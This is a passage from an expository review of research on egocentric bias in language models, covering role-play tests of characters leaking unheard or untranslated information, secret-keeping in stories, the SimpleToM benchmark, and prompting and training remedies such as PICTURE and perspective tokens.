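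Speakers can still leak hidden information after being reminded of what the listener sees. Damen and colleagues had some speakers answer "Which three figures are visible to your addressee?" before every description, much as testers ask models what a director can see. These speakers still referred to the fourth figure, which the addressee couldn't see.

### A scene and its twin

Role-playing systems usually keep a record of who can see, hear and understand what, and pass the whole record to the model that speaks for a character. Zhang tested whether models follow such a record. In one scene, a volunteer, Mira, is present when Alex says the glove is in the church, but the record marks this sentence as inaudible to her. A companion then asks what information Mira got about the item and its location. Speaking as Mira, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B replied that she had heard Alex mention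 the glove in the church. When Zhang asked the model in a separate call whether Mira had heard the sentence, it answered no.

A lucky guess could produce the same reply, so every scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell, and the model's reply changed to the broom and the stairwell. Zhang scores each reply as

D = I(target) − I(foil)

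I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene's hidden fact, and 0 otherwise. I(foil) is defined the same way for the twin scene's hidden fact. D is I(target) − I(foil), and its average over many replies is the net use of the hidden information, in percentage points. If 90 of 100 replies name the object or place from their own scene's fact and 5 name the one from the twin's, net use is 90 − 5 = 85 points.

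The subtraction removes guesses. Suppose a model ignores what Alex says and suggests the church in one reply out of ten. These guesses count as the target in the glove scene and as the foil in the broom scene, so they cancel out across the pair. But net use is an average, so it can't show which replies used the hidden fact.

A model could also score zero by never revealing anything. To catch this, Zhang measured permitted use, which is how often the reply includes the fact when the character can perceive it. A good role-player has low net use of hidden facts and high permitted use.

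### What characters repeat without having heard it

In the first set of scenes, three characters from a role-playing game are each present for a short remark. The remark is either in a language the character doesn't speak (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or in English that the record marks as inaudible. Zhang ran 11 open-weight models on these scenes with reasoning switched off. Net use was 66.7 points for foreign-language remarks when the record only listed the languages the character speaks, and 72.2 points for inaudible English remarks. No model scored below 45 in either condition.

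These figures count replies that name either the object or the place. If a reply has to name both, the figures fall to 47.8 and 54.5 points. The replies draw on the remarks, because when Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the target.

Net use also depended on how the companion worded the question. It was 81.7 points when the companion asked what was said, and about 50 when the question was whether the character had caught it or what to do next. Some of the leak may come from a habit of answering whatever a user asks, but that can't explain all of it, because a character who is only asked "did you catch that?" could answer no.

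For the foreign languages, ten of the 11 models correctly answered a question about what the character could understand in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where the answer was right, net use was still 68.4 points. Zhang asked this question in a separate call, so it can't have changed the replies, whereas Guo and colleagues' visibility question changed their models' moves. The exception was GLM-4.7-Flash, which answered in every scene that the character understood. Two other models often misread the inaudibility mark, so part of their leak comes from misunderstanding the scene.

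Sometimes a character claims not to understand a conversation but reveals what it is about in the same reply. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then added that it was something about the parking lot.

Models used the hidden information much less when the record stated more plainly that the character couldn't hear or understand it. Marking the speech itself as not understood lowered net use by 21.6 points, and a full sentence stating that the character doesn't speak the language lowered it by 32.7. Even with that sentence, net use stayed between 39 and 69 points for six models. Because wording has such large effects, it is risky to rank one kind of ignorance as harder than another. With matching marks in the record, unheard speech leaked 27 points more than foreign speech, but the order reversed when the scene description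 also mentioned that the character couldn't hear.

### Four ways to miss something

Mira's scene belongs to a second set, in which Zhang reduced the record to a single event and invented the characters so that no model could know them from training. Net use was 74.7 points when the hidden event was a remark the character couldn't hear, 35.6 when it was a remark in a foreign language, 60.6 when it was an action out of sight and 72.0 when it was a private message to someone else.

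A model can leak some kinds of hidden information much more often than others. Mistral-Small-24B almost never repeated foreign speech but leaked unheard speech and private messages in most replies. Gemma-4-12B leaked private messages at 79 points and hidden actions at 24. A tester who used only foreign speech would wrongly conclude that Mistral-Small-24B could keep its character's knowledge separate from its own.

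Hidden facts also influenced what the models had characters do. Four of the models chose which of two places the character would search. When Zhang changed the hidden fact so that the object was in place A instead of place B, the models chose A 49 to 63 percentage points more often. This is close to the test needed after GPT-5's perfect score on the violin story, because the character has no false belief that settles the answer.

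The pull towards the true place is probably weaker than the size of the shift suggests. The character has no reason to prefer either place, and Zhang ran the models so that they always gave their most likely answer. A model that leaned only slightly towards the true place would therefore choose it every time.

### Larger and newer models

In two families of models, the leak was greater in the larger model. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use of foreign speech rose from 13.9 points in the model with 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 in the one with 9 billion. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 12.8 in the very small E2B model to 69.7 in the model with 12 billion.

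A very small model may score low because it can't use the hidden fact. It can't leak a Japanese sentence that it can't read, and a model that can barely answer questions will also leak little. Comparing how much models of each size use the fact when allowed to would show whether the small ones were withholding it or failing to use it. Leakage also doesn't keep rising with size. Gemma-4-31B leaked 45.7 points, less than the 12-billion model, and only 3.1 points when the speech itself was marked as not understood.

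Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked. Leakage was at or below 1 point in all four main conditions for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, at or below 5.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and at or below 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five used permitted facts in about 99% of replies, so they didn't avoid leaks just by saying little. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked more, at 26.0 points when the record listed the character's languages and 35.8 when it marked the speech as not understood.

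Size can't explain the difference, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked 71.2 points of foreign speech and 78.3 of unheard speech. The comparison is slightly uneven because three of the proprietary models can't run without some reasoning, while the open-weight models had none. But Sonnet is one of those three, so a little reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model won't leak.

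### The same limit in a different layout

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B leaked far more unheard speech with the game characters (51 and 60 points) than with the stripped-down record (4 and 9 points). To find out why, Zhang started from the stripped-down prompts and swapped in four parts of the game prompts, first one at a time and then all together. The table gives net use of unheard speech when the companion asks what was said.

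| Model | Stripped-down prompt | New system prompt | New character sheet | New state layout | New question | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 62 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 10 | 68 | 19 | 9 | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 26 | 70 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 60 | 47 | 85 | 71 | 100 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | not run | 0 | 0 | not run | 21 |

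Changing only the state layout, which is how the record arranges its information, took Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points, even though every version of the record marked the speech as inaudible. On 96 new scenes, the same change took the model from 0 to 96. The layout had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B in the new scenes, but switching to the other character sheet took that model from 6 to 72. These effects therefore aren't accidents of one batch of scenes.

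The effects of the changes also don't simply add up. Neither of the two changes that Zhang tried on Gemini 3.1 Pro had any effect alone, yet all four together raised its net use to 21 points. A tester who varied one feature at a time would therefore have passed this model. For Sonnet, the new character sheet had a slightly larger effect alone than in combination with the other three changes. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four changes.

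Zhang also tried the reverse, adding features of the stripped-down prompt to the game prompt, but Gemma-4-31B still leaked unheard speech at 50 points. Nobody could have predicted from the two prompts which features would matter, so a low score in one format is poor evidence that a model will score low in another.

### Comparing the remedies

More reasoning did little for most of the open-weight models. Across seven of them, it changed net use of foreign speech by less than a point and lowered net use of unheard speech by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash's net use of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89. One of its reasoning traces included the observation that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but its reply still gave the location of the wallet. Raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from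 low to high lowered its net use of foreign speech from 26 points to 3, with no loss of permitted use.

Another remedy has the model "list only what X can perceive and understand right now" and then answer from the list. On average this lowered net use by 65% and permitted use by only 2 points. It works when the list omits the hidden fact. Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.8-27B and two other models wrote such lists and then leaked almost nothing, but GLM-4.7-Flash put the hidden fact into 91% of its lists for foreign speech. Six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39 to 93% of cases. In these failures the leak moves to the list, where it is at least easier to check.

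In self-filtering, the model first rewrites the scene to keep only what the character can access. Zhang compared this with a character view, in which a program uses the record to filter the scene, replacing each hidden event with what the character could still observe. If Alex hides a glove out of sight, the model reads only that Alex appears to put something away. The table shows the results for six open-weight models.

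| What the character misses | Net use, full scene | Net use, self-filter | Net use, character view | Permitted use, full scene | Permitted use, self-filter | Permitted use, character view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unheard speech | 57.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 89.7% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| Foreign speech | 31.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 91.5% | 62.9% | 87.8% |
| Hidden action | 45.7 | 22.2 | −0.1 | 79.3% | 81.5% | 80.5% |
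| Private message | 56.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 94.2% | 53.0% | 90.9% |

Self-filtering reduced leaks from foreign speech and private messages, but it also reduced permitted use. Qwen3.8-27B shortened a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese, so its permitted use of foreign-language remarks fell from 86% to zero. Self-filtering hardly helped with unheard speech.

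The character view stopped the leak in all 11 open-weight models and removed the effect on where characters search. Deleting the hidden event would also stop the leak, but then the character couldn't mention details they could observe, such as Alex putting something away. In four models, characters reported such details in 32% of replies after deletion, compared with 100% under the character view.

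This is the remedy to choose for someone building a game, provided the record of who perceived what is correct. It doesn't make the model better at setting information aside, because the model no longer has it. The equivalent in the director task would be taking the smallest candle off the shelf.

### A storytelling habit or a failure to hold back?

Zhang suggests that models leak because they were trained on fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what the characters failed to notice. Continuing a scene from the full record follows the same pattern. As evidence, Zhang cites a test in which models wrote the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character. Leakage was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play.

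This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. An author writing Mira's line has to hold back the same fact as an actor playing her, so a model that is simply bad at holding facts back would also leak about equally in both roles. A competent novelist also wouldn't give the translation to a character who doesn't speak the language. The translation would go in the narration, and the models did include the hidden content 95 to 97 percent of the time when narrating. If the models learned a habit of revealing hidden content from fiction, they seem not to have learned that it depends on who is speaking.

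Gemma-4-31B is a problem for the explanation that models leak because they fail to hold information back. It keeps the secret perfectly in one layout and gives it away in another, so it can hold the secret back. It seems instead to miss that the mark in the record limits what it may write. Four models also leaked 40 points less when the prompt included worked examples, as one would expect if they were learning what the task required. But misunderstanding the task doesn't explain well why six models kept leaking after a plain sentence told them that the character didn't speak the language.

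In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether models could withhold information when they weren't playing a character. They gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but when the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one whose secret was a given word. Opus picked correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

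The instruction reduced the leak in most of the models, whereas it increases the leak in people. When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, the guesser was right 97 to 100% of the time for four of the five models, and asking for secrecy lowered this by at least 20 percentage points in each. It made no difference for Opus. In Zhang's scenes, a system prompt that told models to respect the character's limits similarly halved the leak in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B but had no effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Neither study found that these instructions made a model leak more.

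A stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image connected with the secret, made most models overcorrect. Their stories were so far from the secret word's meaning that the guesser usually chose the wrong story, and with Opus the guesser was right only 25% of the time. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at ninety. A reader who expected this could reverse the guess and recover much of the secret. Giving the model another word to focus on worked better for Llama 4. The guesser then did no better than chance on the real secret, but detected the other word 71% of the time. This method resembles the dissertation's advice to think about something else.

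Secrets didn't leak into short jokes at all. For 11 of the 15 secrets, Opus told the same joke about atoms making up everything. A story requires many free choices, and Holtzman and West think a secret can sway the choice between options the model is about equally likely to choose. This might also explain why leaks were rare or absent in the smallest Llama and Gemma models they tested but common in the larger ones, which write more varied stories and keep better track of the prompt.

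The same explanation fits Zhang's search choices, where the character has no reason to prefer one place. It doesn't fit Mira's reply about the glove, because "I didn't hear" was an available and correct answer. The stories also don't show a misjudgment of what a reader knows, so they are evidence about withholding information, not perspective-taking.

A tester could use a task outside fiction to check whether leaks come from a habit learned from novels or a failure of perspective-taking. For example, a model could draft an email for an employee who wasn't copied into an earlier exchange containing the hidden fact. If models leaked just as much in this task, the habit learned from novels would be a poor explanation for the leaks.

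Zhang's scenes are short, come from templates and contain one hidden fact, drawn from 12 objects and 12 places. When a companion asks what happened, there is almost nothing else in the scene to talk about. In a long game with a dozen characters, a model would have more harmless things to say but also far more to keep track of, so the rates could be higher or lower. Zhang tested only models. A person given the same character sheet, record and questions would probably seldom repeat a sentence marked as inaudible, but until someone runs that experiment, there is no human rate to compare with the 72 points.

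## Judging whether size, reasoning, prompts or training removed the bias

A higher score on the test that revealed an egocentric bias doesn't show that the bias is gone. Suppose a model always reports left and right from the camera's viewpoint, so it is wrong whenever the person in the picture faces the camera. Training could teach it to always swap left and right without working out which way the person is facing. It would then get all those pictures right but start failing on people who face away.

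### Telling removal from concealment

If a remedy has removed the bias and not just hidden it, the model should pass four checks:

- It stays correct when both views lead to the same answer. A model that starts to fail there has overcorrected.
- It still uses information that the other person does have. Zhang's role-play tests measured this as permitted use.
- It keeps the gain in new formats and tasks. In the same role-play tests, Gemma-4-31B kept a secret perfectly in one prompt layout and gave it away in another.
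- It acts correctly without a hint that the other person's view matters. One added sentence about what the director knows nearly eliminated hidden-block choices in Guo and colleagues' test, but people who ask for the largest block don't usually add it.

When a question has two possible answers, two sums make overcorrection easy to spot:

discrimination = accuracy when the views agree + accuracy when they differ − 100

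lean = accuracy when the views agree − accuracy when they differ

A model that always gives its own view scores 100% when the views agree and 0% when they differ, so its discrimination is 0 and its lean is +100. If it learns to always give the opposite answer, its lean becomes −100, but its discrimination is still 0. A perfect model has a discrimination of 100 and a lean of 0. A remedy that changes only the lean therefore changes which answer the model favors without making it better at telling the two cases apart.

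A remedy that fails some of these checks can still be useful. For example, Zhang's method of filtering the scene with a program may be all a game developer needs.

### Knowing that someone is unaware, and using it

Much of the evidence on prompts comes from a benchmark that separates stating a person's mental state from applying it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks an important piece of information, and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

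- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (mental state)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (behaviour)
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (judgment)

The stories don't use words such as "sees" and "notices", so a model has to infer that Mary can't see into a closed can. A model that guessed would be right 50% of the time on each question.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
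|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o scored 46 percentage points lower when predicting a character's behaviour, and 80 points lower when judging it, than when asked what the character knew. It called the character's action unreasonable in about 85% of stories, although it almost always recognised that the character didn't know what was wrong. People who answered the same questions about 50 of the stories showed a much smaller drop.

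The judgment question is a little ambiguous, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea even if Mary can't be blamed for it. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and none scored above 30%. Storytelling conventions may also affect answers to the behaviour question, because a reader could expect a two-sentence story to mention mould only if someone is about to find it. But people read the same stories and mostly weren't misled.

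A more serious limitation of the benchmark as a test of remedies is that the main character is unaware of the truth in every story. A model that always answered "no" to the mental-state question would score 100%. This may explain why Llama-3.2-1B got 91.8% on that question while the larger Llama-3.2-3B got 62.1%. Gu and colleagues left out characters who know the truth because a model could answer those stories correctly without considering anyone's beliefs. That makes sense for detecting the bias, but testing a remedy requires such stories to check whether it has made the model assume that characters never know the truth.

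### Larger models

The studies in this table compared smaller and larger models on the same task.

| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM, behaviour | Llama 3.1, 8 and 405 billion parameters | Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 58.2% |
| SimpleToM, judgment | Llama 3.1, 8 and 405 billion | Accuracy fell from 54.6% to 10.0% |
| Role-play, foreign speech | Qwen3.5, 0.8 and 9 billion | Leak rose from 13.9 to 82.7 points |
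| Role-play, foreign speech | Gemma-4, 12 and 31 billion | Leak fell from 69.7 to 45.7 points |
| Card and toy monkey | 103 models, 1 to 90 billion | The best, with 72 billion, got 33.9% |
| Director task, with visibility question | GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra (sizes not public) | Hidden-block choices were 78% and under 1% |

Gu and colleagues think that the models scoring near 50% were guessing. If so, the small model's 54.6% doesn't reflect understanding, and the fall on judgment isn't strange. A model has to connect the mould with the purchase before it can wrongly blame Mary, and a larger model is better at making such connections. The role-play leaks may have the same explanation.

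A larger model is better able both to work out the other person's view and to use information that person lacks. Which ability affects its answers more seems to depend on the task and the training. None of the comparisons isolates size, because developers usually change the training along with it, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result could be due as much to training as to size.

### More reasoning

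If models corrected a first impression by reasoning, then more reasoning should leave less bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this prediction in October 2026 on six biases, including anchoring on numbers. Seven models answered 30 questions about managerial decisions, five for each bias, by choosing an option on a numbered scale. Each question had a plain version and one with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number. The score for anchoring was

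(average answer with the number − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

with the sign set so that a positive score means a shift towards the number. The average was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale.

Kraishan set reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens (word fragments). The amount of reasoning had no reliable effect on anchoring or any of the other five biases. But the limits often failed to control how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three higher limits, GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest of the three. The study is therefore weak evidence about very long reasoning, and with five anchoring questions it could easily have missed a modest effect.

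Kraishan's study provides even less evidence about self-anchoring, because the number in its prompts is arbitrary, whereas effort helps people adjust from starting points they supply themselves. On Epley and colleagues' theory, reasoning could fail in Kraishan's test and still reduce egocentric bias. A perspective task also gives the model something definite to reason about, namely what the other person can see or know. So the study is a good reason to doubt that reasoning cures biases in general, but only a weak reason to expect it to fail on egocentric bias.

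SimpleToM gives more direct evidence. OpenAI's o1 scored 58.8% on behaviour at its normal setting and 60.2% at high reasoning effort. On judgment it scored 32.5% and 33.3%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview did better on judgment than any model in the study that didn't reason at length, but they differ from those models in many other ways, so comparing o1 with itself at two settings is a fairer test of the effect of reasoning.

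Asking for written reasoning helped somewhat. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised their judgment scores by 15 to 25 points, though all three stayed below 40%. Behaviour scores rose by 10 to 13 points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by one point for Llama.

One of GPT-4o's answers suggests why reasoning doesn't help more. In the story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first and alert animal control, but the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake and would probably offer to help carry the box. The model reasoned at some length about the danger, but it started from a fact that only the reader knows, so more reasoning of this kind would just elaborate the egocentric answer.

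Reasoning seems to help only when the model considers what the other person knows. In the role-play tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly stopped leaking foreign speech at higher effort, perhaps because it had started to consider this. That result passes two of the four checks, since the model needed no hint and the character still used what it was entitled to know. Most of the open-weight models in those tests gained little from reasoning.

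### Reminders and worked examples

Gu and colleagues also tried telling the models what to think about. The reminder prompt included the mental-state question and the model's own answer. Another prompt asked the model to think step by step about what each person is aware of. The table gives accuracy on behaviour, then on judgment.

| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
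| None | 49.5%, 15.3% | 58.2%, 10.0% | 67.0%, 24.9% |
| Reminder | 82.8%, 42.2% | 89.5%, 25.8% | 96.9%, 84.1% |
| Think about awareness | 87.4%, 86.7% | 87.5%, 79.9% | 92.7%, 77.8% |
| Reminder and think about awareness | 93.5%, 94.7% | 94.9%, 90.7% | 96.9%, 96.5% |

With enough help, all three models did well on both questions, so they could evidently work out the answers from the stories. But they failed the check for acting without a hint, and a vaguer hint had much less effect. A system prompt asking them to consider everyone's mental state changed behaviour scores by only −2 to +6 points.

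The reminder's effect is also easy to overstate because nobody in these stories knows the hidden fact, so drawing attention to what a character is aware of always pushes the model towards the right answer. A version in which Mary opens the can and sees the mould would show whether the model was using the reminder or had started to favour the action of someone who doesn't know.

In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared the reminder with two ways of using an answered example. In one, they put an answered behaviour question from a related scenario into the prompt. In the other, which they call belief-state test-time training, they used the same example to change the model slightly just before the test:

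1. They attached a small set of extra weights to the top quarter of the model's layers and left its original weights alone.
2. They adjusted the extra weights in three steps to make the right answer to the example more likely.
3. They gave the model the test question.
4. They reset the extra weights before the next question.

For a question with two answers, the adjustment reduces this loss:

loss = −log[ *p*(right) / (*p*(right) + *p*(wrong)) ]

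If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the wrong one 0.6, the fraction is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, and the training pushes it towards 1. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Help given | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Worked example in the prompt | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
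| Test-time training | 99.2% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder and test-time training | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |

With the reminder and the training together, Llama gained 41 points on behaviour questions. The reminder accounts for 34 of them, and the training added 6.5. The worked example raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour questions about as much as the reminder did, but nearly halved its accuracy on judgment questions. Since the example was always a behaviour question, it may have shown the model which action to predict without showing it how to judge one. Judgment accuracy also fell on Qwen2.5-7B, from 74.0% to 45.4%, but rose on GPT-oss-20B, from 3.1% to 26.8%. The example raised behaviour accuracy on all three models, so testing behaviour alone would have missed the two drops in judgment.

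Saxena and colleagues think the gains support the idea that models have relevant social knowledge but don't reliably apply it, though they caution that recovery doesn't prove the models already had the knowledge. The caution is sensible, because a model that learned only to pick the action of an unaware person would improve in the same way. Test-time training also can't remove a bias permanently, because the researchers discard the change after each question.

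The scores also depend heavily on the format. With no help, the same Llama model scored 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% in Gu and colleagues' study, which had the model write its choice. Saxena and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. The two baselines for judgment differ by 28 points, which is more than any remedy in the table changed the judgment score. The reminder raised that score by 8 points in the later study but lowered it by 27 in the earlier one.

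### Deleting what a character doesn't know, or stating it

Another approach is to have the model work out the character's perspective before it answers. SimToM, which Wilf and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with two prompts. The first has the model copy out only the events the character knows about. The second puts the model in the character's role and has it answer from the shortened story. The self-filtering in Zhang's role-play tests works in much the same way.

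The method is weakest at the copying step. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, checked 50 false-belief stories that GPT-3.5 had filtered this way. In 18% of them, GPT-3.5 had kept events the character didn't know about, and in 30% it had deleted events the character did know about. In one story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves, and someone then moves the radish to a bottle. GPT-3.5 deleted both the sentence about the crate and the one about the bottle, then answered that Liam would look in the bottle.

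Jeon and Lee's own method, also called PICTURE, leaves the story whole. It prompts the model to reason step by step about what events the character "does and does not" know about. The model then writes sentences such as "Liam does not know about this event" next to the event. On the same 50 stories, both kinds of mistake became much rarer, at 2% and 6%. When Jeon and Lee added a step in which the model deleted the events the character didn't know about, accuracy on false beliefs in one set of conversations fell from 58.1% to 34.6%.

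They also report accuracy on true beliefs, where the character knows what the reader knows, which lets us check for overcorrection. The next table uses their figures for ToMi, a set of short stories about moved objects, and FANToM, a set of conversations that people leave and rejoin. The last two columns show discrimination and lean, calculated from these figures.

| Test and model | Method | True belief | False belief | Discrimination | Lean |
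|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, GPT-3.5 | Plain question | 69.8% | 64.6% | 34.4 | +5.2 |
| | SimToM | 51.0% | 81.0% | 32.0 | −30.0 |
| | PICTURE | 71.9% | 83.5% | 55.4 | −11.6 |
| ToMi, GPT-4o | Plain question | 64.2% | 80.2% | 44.4 | −16.0 |
| | SimToM | 72.2% | 88.1% | 60.3 | −15.9 |
| | PICTURE | 91.1% | 90.5% | 81.6 | +0.6 |
| FANToM, GPT-4o | Plain question | 89.0% | 52.5% | 41.5 | +36.5 |
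| | SimToM | 84.5% | 79.6% | 64.1 | +4.9 |
| | PICTURE | 79.6% | 91.5% | 71.1 | −11.9 |

On ToMi, SimToM raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on false beliefs by 16 points but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs by 19, and the model became no better at telling the two apart. This is the clearest case in these studies of a higher false-belief score hiding a lack of improvement in discrimination. SimToM did improve GPT-4o's discrimination, but the method needs a model that can filter the story down to what the character knows.

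PICTURE raised discrimination in all three comparisons. It also seems to have overcorrected on FANToM, where accuracy on true beliefs fell by 9 to 21 points for all four models in the main experiment. Some of that fall is harmless, because a model that assumes everyone knows everything does very well on true beliefs and must lose that undeserved advantage when it stops assuming this. But the negative lean shows that GPT-4o did overcorrect.

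Jeon and Lee attribute the gains to inhibition, meaning that the model holds back its response to events the character doesn't know about. This explanation fits GPT-4o's results on FANToM, where it started with a strong egocentric bias, but not its results on ToMi. On ToMi, it already did better on false beliefs than on true ones, and it made its largest gain, 27 points, in stories with nothing to inhibit. In those stories, PICTURE probably helped the model keep track of who was in the room.

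Some of the benefit on ToMi comes instead from rules in the PICTURE and SimToM prompts, such as that a character who leaves a room doesn't know what happens there afterwards. When Jeon and Lee added these rules to an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 55.3% to 78.8%, most of the way to PICTURE's 83.5%. But its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 77.5% to 48.0%. Beyond supplying the rules, PICTURE mainly keeps the model from applying them to characters who never left.

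PICTURE works better on new tasks than the reminder does. It improved GPT-3.5's scores on questions about intentions, desires and what one character thinks another believes, though often by only a few points. It also narrowed the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy in stating beliefs and in predicting actions. On false-belief stories from a third benchmark, BigToM, GPT-4o scored 97.8% on beliefs and 79.5% on actions with a plain question, and 98.8% and 94.1% with PICTURE.

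The method still relies on a hint, because the prompt names the character and asks what they know. Six wordings of the question gave nearly the same accuracy on false beliefs, between 82.3% and 83.5%. Even an instruction to "completely ignore" what the character thinks gave 76.7%, compared with about 57% for an irrelevant remark about the weather or a restaurant. Mentioning the character's thoughts may be enough to make the model consider them, even when the prompt says to ignore them. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, so the results don't show how much the latest ones would gain.

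### Training with perspective tokens

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged, whereas training could in principle make the hint unnecessary. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, tried this in January 2026 with LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open vision-language model from 2023. They gave it new tokens for describing which way a person in a picture is facing:

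1. They added about 700 tokens to the model's vocabulary. Most stand for horizontal or vertical positions in the picture, and eight stand for directions in which a body can face.
2. They took photographs containing one person, marked the shoulders and hips, and calculated the body's direction from the shoulders.
3. They trained the model to write the position tokens and then the direction token for each photograph.
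4. Over ten rounds of training, they replaced more and more of these exercises with left-right questions from the person's viewpoint. In some the model learned to write out its reasoning, and in others to answer at once.

The direction comes from the differences Δ*x* and Δ*y* between the positions of the right shoulder and the left one:

angle = atan2(−Δ*y*, Δ*x*)

Here atan2 gives the angle of the line from the left shoulder to the right one. If the shoulders are level, with the left one 140 pixels from the left edge of the picture and the right one 200 pixels from it, then Δ*x* is 60 and the angle is 0°. The person has their back to the camera, so their left and right match the camera's. If the two positions are swapped, the angle is 180° and the person faces the camera, so their left and right are reversed.

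The next table gives the results for these tokens, averaged over immediate answers and written reasoning. Leonard and Murray trained the control model on the same information in ordinary words.

| Test | Model | Same left and right | Reversed | Discrimination | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-made scenes | Untrained | 100% | 0% | 0 | +100 |
| | New tokens | 95% | 95% | 90 | 0 |
| Toy-figure scenes | Untrained | 100% | 27% | 27 | +73 |
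| | New tokens | 100% | 78% | 78 | +22 |
| COCO photographs | Untrained | 83% | 14% | −3 | +69 |
| | New tokens | 58% | 86% | 44 | −28 |
| | Ordinary words | 71% | 89% | 60 | −18 |

On the computer-made scenes, the untrained model always answered from its own viewpoint. After training, it got 95% of the reversed scenes right, and 100% when a separate program had supplied the shoulder positions for training. It can't have learned just to swap left and right, because it was still correct on nearly all the scenes that needed no swap. It did equally well with and without reasoning first, so on this narrow task it passes the check for taking another's perspective without a hint.

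The results on photographs are less encouraging. Accuracy on people who share the camera's left and right fell from 83% to 58%, and the lean changed sign, which is consistent with overcorrection. But the test sets are very small. The percentages fit a set of 12 such photographs, so the fall would be from ten right answers to seven. Scores on the computer-made scenes move in steps of 10 percentage points, which suggests only ten scenes of each kind.

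A second set of tokens gives the position and facing direction of both the viewer and the object in question. It doesn't use shoulders, so it also works for animals and chairs. On a benchmark that includes them, it raised accuracy from 40% to 62%. Like the first set, it lowered accuracy on the photographs that need no swap, here from 80% to 65%, but both sets were tested on the same small collection of images, so the second drop does not independently confirm the first.

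Teaching a model to describe orientation before answering seems to matter more than whether it does so in dedicated tokens or ordinary words. Leonard and Murray conclude that a model needs dedicated tokens to overcome the bias fully, but their own control makes this doubtful. Training with ordinary words did worse on the computer-made scenes but better on the photographs, and it matched the second set of tokens on the benchmark with animals and chairs.

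They also found that some units inside the untrained model already responded differently to people facing towards and away from the camera, and that more units did so after training. They take this to mean that the model had useful information about orientation that it wasn't using. The comparison counted every unit that passed a test at the 5% level, so about one in twenty would pass by chance. Still, their interpretation fits the turntable experiments, where models' internal activity also held more information about rotation than their answers did.

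All of these tests involve judging left and right. Nobody has shown that the trained model can tell which objects a director can't see, read a card from the other side, or keep a character from repeating something they didn't hear. The training seems to have taught the model a real spatial skill, but these tests don't establish a general tendency to consider other viewpoints.

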